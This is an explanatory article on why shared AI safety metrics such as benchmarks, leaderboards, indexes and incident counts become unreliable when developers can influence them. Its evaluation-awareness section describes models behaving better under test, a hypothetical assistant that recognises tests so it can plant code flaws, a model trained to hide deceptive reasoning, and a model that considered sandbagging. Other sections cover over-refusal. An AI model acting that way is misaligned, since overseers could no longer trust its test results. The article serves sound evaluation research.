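# Reliability of shared AI safety metrics that several developers can influence

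## What shared safety metrics are and when they are informative

A shared safety metric is a figure that many people use to judge the safety of AI systems from several developers. It may be a score on a common test, a place in a ranking, a grade in an index or a count of incidents. Customers, investors and regulators rely on these figures because few of them can examine the systems themselves. Developers know this, and one can often improve its figure without making its systems safer. This also changes what its rivals' figures mean, even though the rivals' systems have not changed.

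One such metric is the Risk Index, a table in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* that ranks leading AI models on six tests of risky behaviour. One test measures how useful a model is for answering dual-use biology questions, whose answers could serve medicine or a weapon. Another measures how well a model resists jailbreaks, prompts that get around its safeguards. A third measures how easily pressure leads it to state falsehoods. The Center averages the six results into a score from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. According to *AISN 66*, a repost of the newsletter, the Center runs the tests itself, so every model takes the same ones.

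A different kind of metric is the yearly total of incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024.

The Risk Index compares models by their average performance on six tests. Whether the models that did better cause less harm in use depends on how well the tests match what people do with them. The incident total shows that the database took in 55% more reports. It covers all developers together, so it doesn't favour any of them, and it can't give a rate of harm without a figure for how much people used AI in each year.

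### Terms

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, defines a benchmark roughly as a set of test data and a rule for scoring the answers, which a research community shares to compare models. A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by their scores. An incident statistic is a count or rate of reported events in which an AI system did harm or nearly did. An aggregate is one figure computed from the results of several developers, tests or reports. For example, the Risk Index is computed from tests and the figure of 362 from reports.

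Some aggregates involve much human judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. In its July 2026 edition, grades ranged from a C+ for Anthropic (2.66 on a scale where an A+ is 4.3) to an F for Mistral (0.33). The grades cover company practice as well as models, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that they do not certify how safely any model performs in production.

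These metrics are all meant to estimate latent safety, which is how safe a system is in use and which nobody observes directly. A metric is informative if its value should change a careful observer's estimate of latent safety. This standard is low, so an informative metric can still be far too weak to support a decision based on it.

Much of the evidence on how scores become unreliable comes from capability tests. Stanford HAI found that nearly all leading developers report capability results, while reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks remains sparse. The arithmetic below applies to both kinds of test, but capability leaderboards cannot establish how hard developers try to raise a safety score.

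### Three uses

For a hospital choosing between two AI developers, only the difference between their safety scores matters. If a test is too easy and raises every developer's score by the same amount, the error does not affect the comparison.

Tracking the whole field over time also requires the measure to stay the same from year to year. The Future of Life Institute prints each company's previous grade next to the new one. Of the eight companies with both grades, four had lower grades in the Summer 2026 edition than in the Winter 2025 edition, and one, Meta, had a higher grade. The lower grades are evidence of worse practice only to the extent that the graders assessed the same things as strictly as before.

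The hardest use of a shared metric is to trigger a decision at a threshold, because the score's absolute level must be accurate, at least near the threshold. Eriksson and colleagues point out that benchmarks will help decide which general-purpose models count as carrying systemic risk under the EU AI Act. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that frontier developers have also tied their own deployment decisions to internal capability thresholds. Both kinds of threshold concern capability rather than safety, and a developer may well prefer to score low on them, but the same reasoning applies with the direction of the incentive reversed.

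### A model of the score

The simplest useful model splits a score, on a scale where higher means safer, into three parts:

score = latent safety + inflation + noise

Inflation is the part that comes from effort aimed at the metric and not from greater safety. Noise is chance: which questions happened to be on the test, which of its possible answers the model happened to give. If the three parts vary independently from one developer to the next, their variances add up, and the share of the variance in scores that is due to safety is

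Var(safety) / (Var(safety) + Var(inflation) + Var(noise))

If the variances of safety, inflation and the third part are 1, 0 and 0.25, safety accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in scores. If inflation instead varies across developers as much as safety does, with a variance of 1, that share drops to 1/2.25, or about 44%. When all three parts are normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen developers is the safer one about 85% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. The metric is still informative in the second case, since guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

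A longer test does little about inflation. Dave and colleagues' simulation makes the usual statistical assumption that the variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the number of test items. Four times as many items would therefore cut the noise variance in the example from 0.25 to about 0.06. This would raise the share from 80% to 94% without inflation, but only from 44% to 48% with it.

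The share also depends on which developers are compared. If their systems are all about equally safe, say with a variance of 0.25, even an entirely honest test yields a share of only 50%. A benchmark's reliability is therefore specific to the group of developers it compares.

An observer sees only the spread of the scores and has to guess how much each of these variances contributes to it. Repeated testing gives an estimate of the noise, but benchmark builders often skip it. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks, of which no more than ten involved multiple evaluations or reported statistical significance. Separating safety from inflation requires information beyond the scores.

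A score can also rise because a model has become more capable in general, even if nobody was aiming at the safety test, and the formula has no separate term for this. Such a rise misleads an observer who wants to know about safety as much as inflation does. Ren and others, cited by Eriksson and colleagues, found that several widely used safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability.

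How inflation affects the three uses depends on how evenly developers inflate their scores. In a simplified example without noise, three developers have latent safety of 50, 60 and 70, and the pass mark is 65.

| Case | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Average | At or above 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inflation | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 | C |
| Everyone adds 10 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 | B and C |
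| Only A adds 25 | 75 | 60 | 70 | 68.3 | A and C |

When everyone adds 10, the ranking and the gaps between scores stay the same. The inflation has no variance across developers, so the formula gives the same share as before. But the average rises by 10 points with no gain in safety, and B passes a mark that it should fail. (If everyone had also added 10 the previous year, the change from year to year would be correct and only the level would be wrong.) When A alone adds 25, the least safe developer ranks first, the average rises by 8.3 points with no gain in safety, and A passes. Equal inflation thus makes the trend and any fixed threshold unreliable, and unequal inflation makes the comparison between developers unreliable as well. A high share in the formula therefore supports using the metric only to compare developers.

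Independence is the weakest assumption here. Less safe developers may inflate their scores more because they have more to hide. With variances of 1, 1 and 0.25 and a covariance of −0.5 between safety and inflation, the squared correlation between score and safety (which equals the share when the parts are independent) falls to 20%. If safer developers inflate more, with a covariance of +0.5, it rises to 69%, and the ranking stays fairly accurate even though the scores overstate the differences between developers.

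### Influence on an entry and influence on the metric

So far, each developer has changed its own score without changing the test. Anyone with a say in the metric, including a developer, can also change its items, weights and definitions, or the group it compares.

The choice of test items matters because a test is hardest on the models used to develop it. Scale Labs publishes a safety leaderboard based on 500 adversarial prompts, which experienced testers developed against a balanced set of leading models to limit bias. If the testers had used only one company's model, the prompts would have exposed that model's weaknesses and few of those in other companies' models.

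Changing the weights in an index can change its ranking even when the underlying results stay the same. In the Future of Life Institute's index, xAI ranks seventh, behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. It has better grades than both for risk assessment and safety frameworks, but worse grades for current harms. Enough weight on the first two domains would put xAI ahead, and no set of weights is neutral.

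Definitions have the same effect on counts. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports 362 incidents in one database over a whole year, while the OECD's separate monitor reached 435 in a single month. As the variance example showed, a metric separates developers better when the comparison group includes very unequal ones.

If a developer influences a single entry, it inflates one score, and an evaluator who discovers this can remove that score. Influencing the metric itself changes what every score measures, including the scores of developers who had no part in it. This kind of influence is also harder to call misconduct, because somebody has to choose the metric's items and weights.

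### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The worry that a measure becomes less reliable under pressure predates AI testing and came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, Bank of England economists estimated equations for the demand for money. Hacche (1974), in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, recounts that one of them, Price, concluded that the equations explained past movements well enough to guide policy. The British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". That paper dates back to a July 1975 conference in Sydney, and the Reserve Bank of Australia lists it as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

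*Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry carried on a central-banking blog and evidently written by Goodhart himself, says that relationships between money and incomes broke down in many countries at that time. The oil shock was an obvious possible cause, but the breakdown was worst for whichever monetary aggregate the authorities had chosen as their target. The entry also calls the law a throwaway line based on limited observation. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the auditing of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997).

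Campbell's law comes from the evaluation of social programmes. In a 1970s paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a social indicator is used for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He illustrated both effects with police departments judged by the proportion of crimes they solved. Officers corrupted the indicator by failing to record complaints. Justice was also corrupted, because burglars got lighter sentences for confessing to further unsolved burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed.

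Another of his cases comes from Texarkana, where schools paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to actual test items. Most observers thought this a scandal, but the contractors replied that the agreed goal was only to raise scores on that test. People still disagreed about whether contractors could drill pupils on similar items from other tests. AI benchmarks have the same two problems. Contamination occurs when a benchmark's actual items are in a model's training data, and training on the test task occurs when a developer prepares a model for that kind of question without using the items.

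Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one of his examples, people distrusted Chicago's voting figures despite elaborate safeguards but trusted its census figures, which had hardly any. He attributed this to the jobs and money that depended on the votes, whereas nothing political had depended on the census until recently. If he was right, a safety metric that nobody acts on may be the most accurate one available.

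The score model covers only the first half of Campbell's law, because inflating a score in the model doesn't change latent safety. But if a developer moves staff from untested hazards to tested ones, latent safety can fall while the score rises.

"Goodhart's law" has since become a name for several different failures, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort into four variants:

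- Regressional: whoever selects for a high score on an imperfect measure also selects for noise, so the winner is usually less good than its score.
- Extremal: selection pushes scores into a range where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the party that relies on the measure intervenes in a way that itself breaks the link between measure and goal.
- Adversarial: somebody else, with different goals, acts on the measure or its causes and so destroys its value.

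The regressional variant can occur even when no developer acts in bad faith or tries to influence the metric, and it is the easiest to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends using Bayes' rule. In the normal version of the score model, this means multiplying a score's distance from the average by the share of score variance that comes from latent safety. If that share is 80%, a score 2 points above average gives an estimate of latent safety 1.6 points above average. In the adversarial variant, developers inflate their scores, and the correction is only as good as the observer's estimate of that inflation.

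The effect of optimizing a measure also depends on how its errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure further stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The law is more likely to hold when the tail is long. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign form, so collapse is not inevitable.

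The variance of inflation can mislead on its own. Suppose one developer in ten adds 3.33 points to its score and the other nine add nothing. The variance is 1 and the share is 44%, as before. Scores among the nine honest developers are as reliable as they would be without inflation, but the developer that inflated its score will usually take first place, which gets most of the attention.

### What several developers add

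Goodhart's example involved a single authority and the target it had chosen, but when several developers share one metric, much of the problem comes from how they affect each other.

Rank is relative. In the last row of the table above, C loses first place even though its score is still 70. Someone who sees only the ranking cannot tell whether C got worse, A got safer, or A focused on doing well on the test.

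It is hard to assign blame when a shared metric degrades. Once the share has fallen from 80% to 44%, no one can tell from the scores which developers lowered it, and each can say, perhaps truthfully, that its own part was small. A metric may also degrade without any developer intending it. In a simulation by Dave and colleagues, six model providers learn from their results which investments raise benchmark scores fastest. Where the benchmarks weight abilities differently from the users, a gap opens between scores and user satisfaction, although no provider sets out to cheat. Dave and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, because the gap is partly built into the structure of the simulation.

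Inflation hurts everyone who uses the metric, including honest developers, customers and regulators. Suppose an honest developer scores 2 points above the average. If nobody inflates, a careful reader would estimate that its latent safety is 1.6 points above the average. Once others inflate and the share of score variance that reflects latent safety falls to 44%, the same reader, who can't tell which developers are honest, would lower that estimate to 0.9 points. A developer that inflates its score bears only part of this loss but keeps all of its gain in rank.

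## How a developer can raise a safety score without making its model safer

In the score model, inflation is a single number, but developers can produce it in several ways, some of which involve no intent to mislead. A developer may train its model on the kinds of questions used in a safety test, or make the model refuse more requests. It may build a more capable model, which scores higher on some safety tests because of its capability alone. A model may also detect a test and behave better during it than in use. How evenly each of these raises scores across developers matters, because only unequal inflation distorts comparisons between them.

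### Contamination and training on the test task

A model trained on a benchmark's items can recall the answers, and deleting exact copies of the items from the training data does not solve this problem. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave the open model Olmo 3 further training, called fine-tuning, on a small set of worked solutions. The solutions were to murder mysteries from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, or to semantic duplicates, which are puzzles with much the same content in a different form. The model's score rose from 66.0 to 87.1 with the exact puzzles and to between 85.8 and 86.8 with three kinds of duplicate. Part of the gain may be real skill at such puzzles, because a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the solutions. But a developer who removed only the exact copies would have kept nearly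 all of the gain.

Models with internet access can also look up answers during a test. The US standards agency NIST reported on a web page in late 2025 that the evaluation company Scale AI had caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered their performance by about 15%. NIST points out that such loopholes penalise models that keep to the intent of the test, so they inflate scores unevenly. Both of these findings come from capability tests. A safety test with published items has the same weakness, but these findings don't show how often anyone exploits it.

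A developer can train a model on the test task without using any of the test's items. It can add question-and-answer data to the model's early training, rewrite training text to look like test questions, or choose the data set that gives the best benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) named this practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* and do not regard it as misconduct. They asked how much of language models' apparent progress it explained.

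They took 56 base models, which are models that have not yet had the training that turns them into chat assistants. The tests were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They split the models at November 2023, because developers' technical reports from about then began to describe practices of this kind. To compare old and new models fairly, they fitted the equation

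accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of a guess. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is how much higher newer models score than older ones trained with the same computing power. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data for each benchmark and tested them again. They used roughly 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematical examples for GSM8K. The newer models' leads on both benchmarks shrank until they were no longer statistically significant. The extra training had improved the older models' scores a lot but the newer models' scores only a little, as one would expect if the newer models had already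 had similar training.

Two further experiments support this reading. In the first, the researchers gave copies of older models extra practice and compared them with the originals, which recreated a gap of about the same size. The gap disappeared when they fine-tuned both the copies and the originals. The second experiment used two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, where a model's answer is normally the option it finds most probable as a continuation of the text. Newer models had no clear lead on these benchmarks, but when the researchers put the same questions into MMLU's multiple-choice format, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Memorised questions can hardly explain this, since only the format had changed.

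Training on the test task favoured some developers over others and exaggerated progress over time. After all the models received the same fine-tuning, they moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21. On MMLU the average was 4.8 places and the maximum 16. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models had looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 and the research models called Pythia, but afterwards all three families performed about equally for their computing power. The improvement since November 2023 in accuracy for a given amount of computing power shrank to a sixth of its previous size.

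This correction, called tune-before-test, has practical limits. The evaluator must be able to fine-tune every model, pay for the computing and find suitable data. A developer's private practice data may also be better than anything the evaluator has.

These numbers describe capability tests from 2022 to 2024 and don't measure how hard developers train for safety tests. But the mechanism needs only a recognisable type of question and data that resemble it, and both exist for safety tests. Some developers also have inside knowledge of these tests. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025), which introduced version 1.0 of a widely supported safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, has co-authors from Google DeepMind, Meta and NVIDIA. The benchmark's builders knew that a misleading score could be dangerous. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*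 (2025), work on the previous version had identified problems that could give people a false sense of safety, and the list of those problems grew into BenchRisk, a register of the ways benchmarks fail.

The closest evidence from a safety test comes from *AIR-BENCH Live*, in which Naphade and colleagues (2026) rewrote the harmful requests in a 2024 benchmark and ran 14 models on both versions in English, with the same model judging both. The average score fell by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, but DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.20 and Kimi K2 lost 0.19, while GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 lost 0.02 each and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 0.01. Among the 12 models whose answers did not come from a filter, Kimi K2 dropped from second place to seventh.

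This pattern would appear if some developers had trained their models on prompts like the old ones. It could also appear even without such training if some models were more vulnerable to appeals to authority, a jailbreak technique that opens half of the new requests. Either way, the 2024 ranking did not hold for requests on the same subjects in different words.

### General capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of those results that varied most across the models. They used this sum, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score. For each safety benchmark, they then computed the rank correlation between the models' capability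 scores and their safety scores, with the safety scores oriented so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 1 means that the safety benchmark ranks the models exactly by capability.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.787 |
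| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.285 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.284 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking in text games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.875 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked general capability more closely than a typical capability benchmark tracked the others. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measured capability, and they called the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing". On the benchmarks in the last few rows, however, a developer that builds a more capable model can expect a worse score.

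The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of this on the same test, MMLU. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while the correlation for a measure of calibration error alone was 0.201. The Brier score tracks accuracy more closely because it adds to the calibration error a second term, which shrinks as the model gets more answers right. For example, on questions with two possible outcomes, a perfectly calibrated model that is always 60% sure has a Brier score of 0.24, and one that is always 90% sure has a score of 0.09. Lower is better, so the second model looks better calibrated, although neither has any calibration error.

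The models in that survey, such as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, are now several generations old. Later studies have each looked at one or a few benchmarks, with mixed results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks including R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. R-Judge's headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU. The share of safe records that a model labelled correctly had a correlation with MMLU of only 0.16, down from 0.85 in the first nine models tested. A finding of safetywashing can therefore depend on the measure and on which models are in the sample.

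Tests of behaviour show a weaker link. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take harmful actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and capability. It measured capability with the LMArena leaderboard, which Ren and colleagues had treated as a test of alignment under its former name. Wang and colleagues also scored models on avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and more knowledgeable models did somewhat worse (a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models). When they expanded the sample to 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, but the uncertainty is too large to say that it really changed.

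*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared ten leading models in ten languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where a model scored higher on MMLU (a correlation of −0.47). The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers subtracted each model's and each language's average. So a model was not especially easy to attack in the languages it handled unusually badly. But subtracting the averages also removes the overall differences between models, so the second result doesn't show whether developers of more capable models get better safety scores.

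The newer results fit a distinction that Ren and colleagues tentatively suggested. Scores on tests of whether a model knows what is right or recognises danger tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of what it does often don't. A shared metric made up of tests of knowledge and recognition would therefore favour the developers with the most computing power.

One reply is that capability sometimes does make a system safer. A model that knows more about medicine will presumably give less wrong advice about doses, and a test that records this improvement is not misleading. Ren and colleagues accept much of this. They write that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, and that a valid safety property that correlates strongly with capability will probably improve as models grow. But they argue that safety researchers should not focus their effort on problems that this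 growth will solve anyway.

A customer choosing a model can still use a valid safety test whose scores correlate highly with general capability, but the correlation is a reason not to read the score as a measure of safety in general. The same growth in capability that raises a model's TruthfulQA score also gives it more of the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests for.

### Refusing more

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) observes that researchers generally measure safety as the refusal of harmful questions, although newer work also considers whether the answers are helpful. AIR-BENCH Live also measures refusal. It gives 1 point for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance, so a program that refused everything would get a perfect score.

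GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00, which Naphade and colleagues attribute entirely to moderation in the developers' interfaces that blocked every prompt before it reached the model. A filter like this may well protect people who use the model through that interface. But the score doesn't measure how the model itself would respond, or how many harmless requests the filter would also have blocked.

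A model can refuse more harmful requests because it has become better at telling them from harmless ones, or because it now refuses requests at a lower level of apparent risk. Suppose that a model gives every request a risk rating, that the ratings of harmful and harmless requests are each normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and that harmful requests average two standard deviations higher. If the model refuses everything above the midpoint between the two averages, it refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. Lowering the cut-off by one standard deviation raises these figures to 98% and 50%. A benchmark of only harmful requests would show the 14-point gain but not the increase in refusals of harmless requests.

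A developer can change the cut-off just by adding a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) examined instructions such as "Avoid helping with unsafe requests." These instructions changed how readily models refused more than how well they told safe requests from unsafe ones.

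Paired tests reveal the difference by including harmless requests that look dangerous. One of them, XSTest, has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, as *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes it, and refusals of the safe ones measure over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used XSTest and three other benchmarks to test 21 open-weight models, many of them small or from earlier generations. They computed two rates: the share of harmless prompts that a model refused and the share of harmful prompts that it answered unsafely. On OR-Bench, a benchmark of borderline requests, five of the models had these results:

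| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Qwen and Llama scored almost the same on harmful prompts, but Llama refused about 14 times as many harmless ones. Airavata refused by far the most harmless prompts and still answered more than a tenth of the harmful ones.

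Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, practically zero. Making a given model more cautious can still make it refuse more harmless requests, but differences in how well the models tell requests apart can hide this trade-off. In an experiment in *UpSafe°C* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning for safety raised the share of difficult but harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model refused outright from 26.23% to 39.88%. The paper's own training method kept the share to 30.11%, so the increase depends partly on how a developer trains for safety.

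Tests that ask a model to judge safety can reward the same one-sidedness. R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Wang and colleagues calculated the F1 of a program that always answers "unsafe". It would catch every unsafe record, and since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, 52.7% of its verdicts would be correct, giving an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones.

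AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can score well just by being incompetent. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller of the 18 models in Wang and colleagues' main comparison, had the highest score, 0.89. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe.

Raising a score by refusing more is only partly inflation, because a model that declines more harmful requests does produce less harmful text. For some uses, that benefit outweighs a lot of annoyance. A harmful-request score becomes misleading when readers take it as evidence of good judgement, or use it to compare developers that set different cut-offs for refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal tendencies stayed fairly stable within a model family over several generations, with Llama models refusing more and Qwen models less. Developers evidently do set different cut-offs,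 and the effect favours some of them year after year.

The paired tests also have a weakness, because their results can depend on which model judges the answers. Al Hasan and Biswas used two models as judges, which agreed closely about over-refusal but differed substantially about which answers were harmful. The harmfulness results, which safety rankings usually publish, were therefore less stable than the over-refusal results.

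### Evaluation awareness

Every safety test assumes that a model behaves roughly the same under test as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can break this assumption even if no one intends it to. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, describe an experiment with digital organisms whose designers checked how fast they replicated and removed the fast ones. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly during the checks and fast at all other times. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently during emissions tests, but people had written their software to do so.

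Whether awareness changes a score depends on how often a model recognises a test and on what it does then. If a is the share of test cases that it recognises, t its rate of safe behaviour in those cases and s its rate in cases that it takes for real use, then

score = s + a(t − s)

Suppose two developers' models both behave safely in every case they recognise as a test and in 90% of other cases, including those in real use. If the first model recognises 80% of the test cases and the second recognises 10%, their scores are 98% and 91%. The second appears to fail more than four times as often, although they are equally safe in real use and neither developer has tried to influence the result.

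An evaluator who knew a and t could solve the equation for s, but the answer is very sensitive to errors when a is high. For the first model, the correct value of a, 80%, gives s = 90%, while an estimate of 90% would give s = 80%.

Measuring a is difficult. A common approach is to count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) warns against relying on one overall rate, because models think of tests in different ways and act accordingly. According to its subtitle, a "capabilities framing predicts compliance". A model may be more likely to carry out a harmful request if it thinks the request is a test of its abilities. Then t is lower than s, and awareness makes the model look less safe than it is. Two developers that report the same rate of awareness could therefore have scores that are wrong in opposite directions.

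A low rate may also result from how a developer trained its model. Kovařík and colleagues report that when OpenAI penalised a model for showing deceptive reasoning, the model eventually learned to hide the signs of it but continued the behaviour. Similarly, a developer could lower the measured rate by training its model not to mention tests, without changing its other behaviour.

Awareness of being tested seems to differ systematically between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models from seven families, relates it to a model's family, size and type of training. Developers' models differ in all three respects, so awareness is unlikely to shift their scores by equal amounts. The study calls benchmark scores "optimistic upper bounds" on safety, which is right if awareness makes models behave better, but the evidence on framing suggests it doesn't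 always.

Kovařík and colleagues also conclude that evaluators must allow for models that behave strategically. Their example is a company that tests a coding assistant 1,000 times before using it 10,000 times. The company initially considers it equally likely that the assistant is sound or that it is malicious and aims to plant security flaws in its code. If a malicious assistant planted a flaw in 1% of tasks at random, its probability of passing all 1,000 tests would be 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. In that case, a clean record would be very strong evidence that the assistant is sound.

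The calculation assumes that the assistant behaves at random. If a malicious assistant can recognise every test, it will write secure code in all 1,000 of them, just as a sound one would. Both kinds of assistant are then certain to pass, so a clean record leaves the odds at 50:50, and another 10,000 tests would not change them. But if the assistant cannot tell tests from real tasks, it can't plant flaws in real tasks without risking discovery in a test.

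The argument Kovařík and colleagues make applies even if present models do not scheme, or do so only in contrived settings. It requires only that a model act as if it were reasoning strategically, and the digital organisms met that condition without reasoning at all. However, a model that recognises a test may still answer correctly. In one case they describe, Claude 3.7 recognised a test in which a high biology score would prevent its release, considered giving wrong answers on purpose, and then submitted the correct ones. The argument deserves more weight for models that are better at telling tests from real use.

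### When preparing for a test is real improvement

Developers could fairly object that much of what this section treats as score inflation is good engineering. If a test measures whether a model resists jailbreaks and a developer trains its model to resist them, the developer has done what the test was meant to encourage. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make a related point about the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where the high altitude favoured runners who had trained at altitude. The organisers never banned such training, and it became a standard way to prepare.

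Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, offer a way to separate the two kinds of preparation. In their model, a person being evaluated divides effort among several activities, each of which raises some features. The evaluator sees the features but not the effort. Some activities also improve what the evaluator cares about, and others are gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan work out exactly when a scoring rule can make the desired kind of effort the best choice.

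Suppose an hour of real safety work raises a test score by 2 points and an hour of drilling on that test's format raises it by 3. A developer that cares only about the score will drill, and a bigger reward for high scores won't change that. Now suppose the evaluator adds up the scores from two tests. If safety work helps on both and drilling helps on only one, an hour of safety work adds 4 points and an hour of drilling still adds 3, so the developer will work on safety. If the two tests share a format, drilling adds 6 points and the developer will drill. Drilling for one test can realistically help on another with the same format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks also removed the newer models' lead on the multiple-choice versions of ARC and HellaSwag.

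Effort on a test counts as improvement to the extent that its benefits carry over to cases outside the test. After jailbreak training, for example, the model would also have to resist attacks its developer did not practise against, in other languages and in conversations that don't look like tests, without refusing many more harmless requests.

Comparing results across safety tests gives some idea of how far improvement on one carries over to others. Wang and colleagues compared 19 models' results on AgentHarm with their resistance to a separate set of jailbreaks and found a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. Results on R-Judge and on InjecAgent, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, did not correlate significantly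 with jailbreak resistance. These are correlations between finished models, not effects of training, but they don't support the idea that work on one safety problem will automatically help with the others.

A model's safety can vary even within a single kind of harm. Al Hasan and Biswas found that models were good at refusing hateful prompts about racial and religious groups but much worse at refusing those about disability. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 8.99% of the prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group and model in the study. A developer that worked only on the groups a test covers could earn a high score and leave other groups unprotected.

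Repeated testing could shift developers' incentives towards real safety work. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) summarises a later version of Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, by Harris and others, in which real improvements last into future rounds but gaming has to be repeated each round. The evaluator can then encourage a wider range of good behaviour. This applies to a safety benchmark only if the test changes enough between rounds to make old drilling useless, because the benefits of drilling for a fixed format also last.

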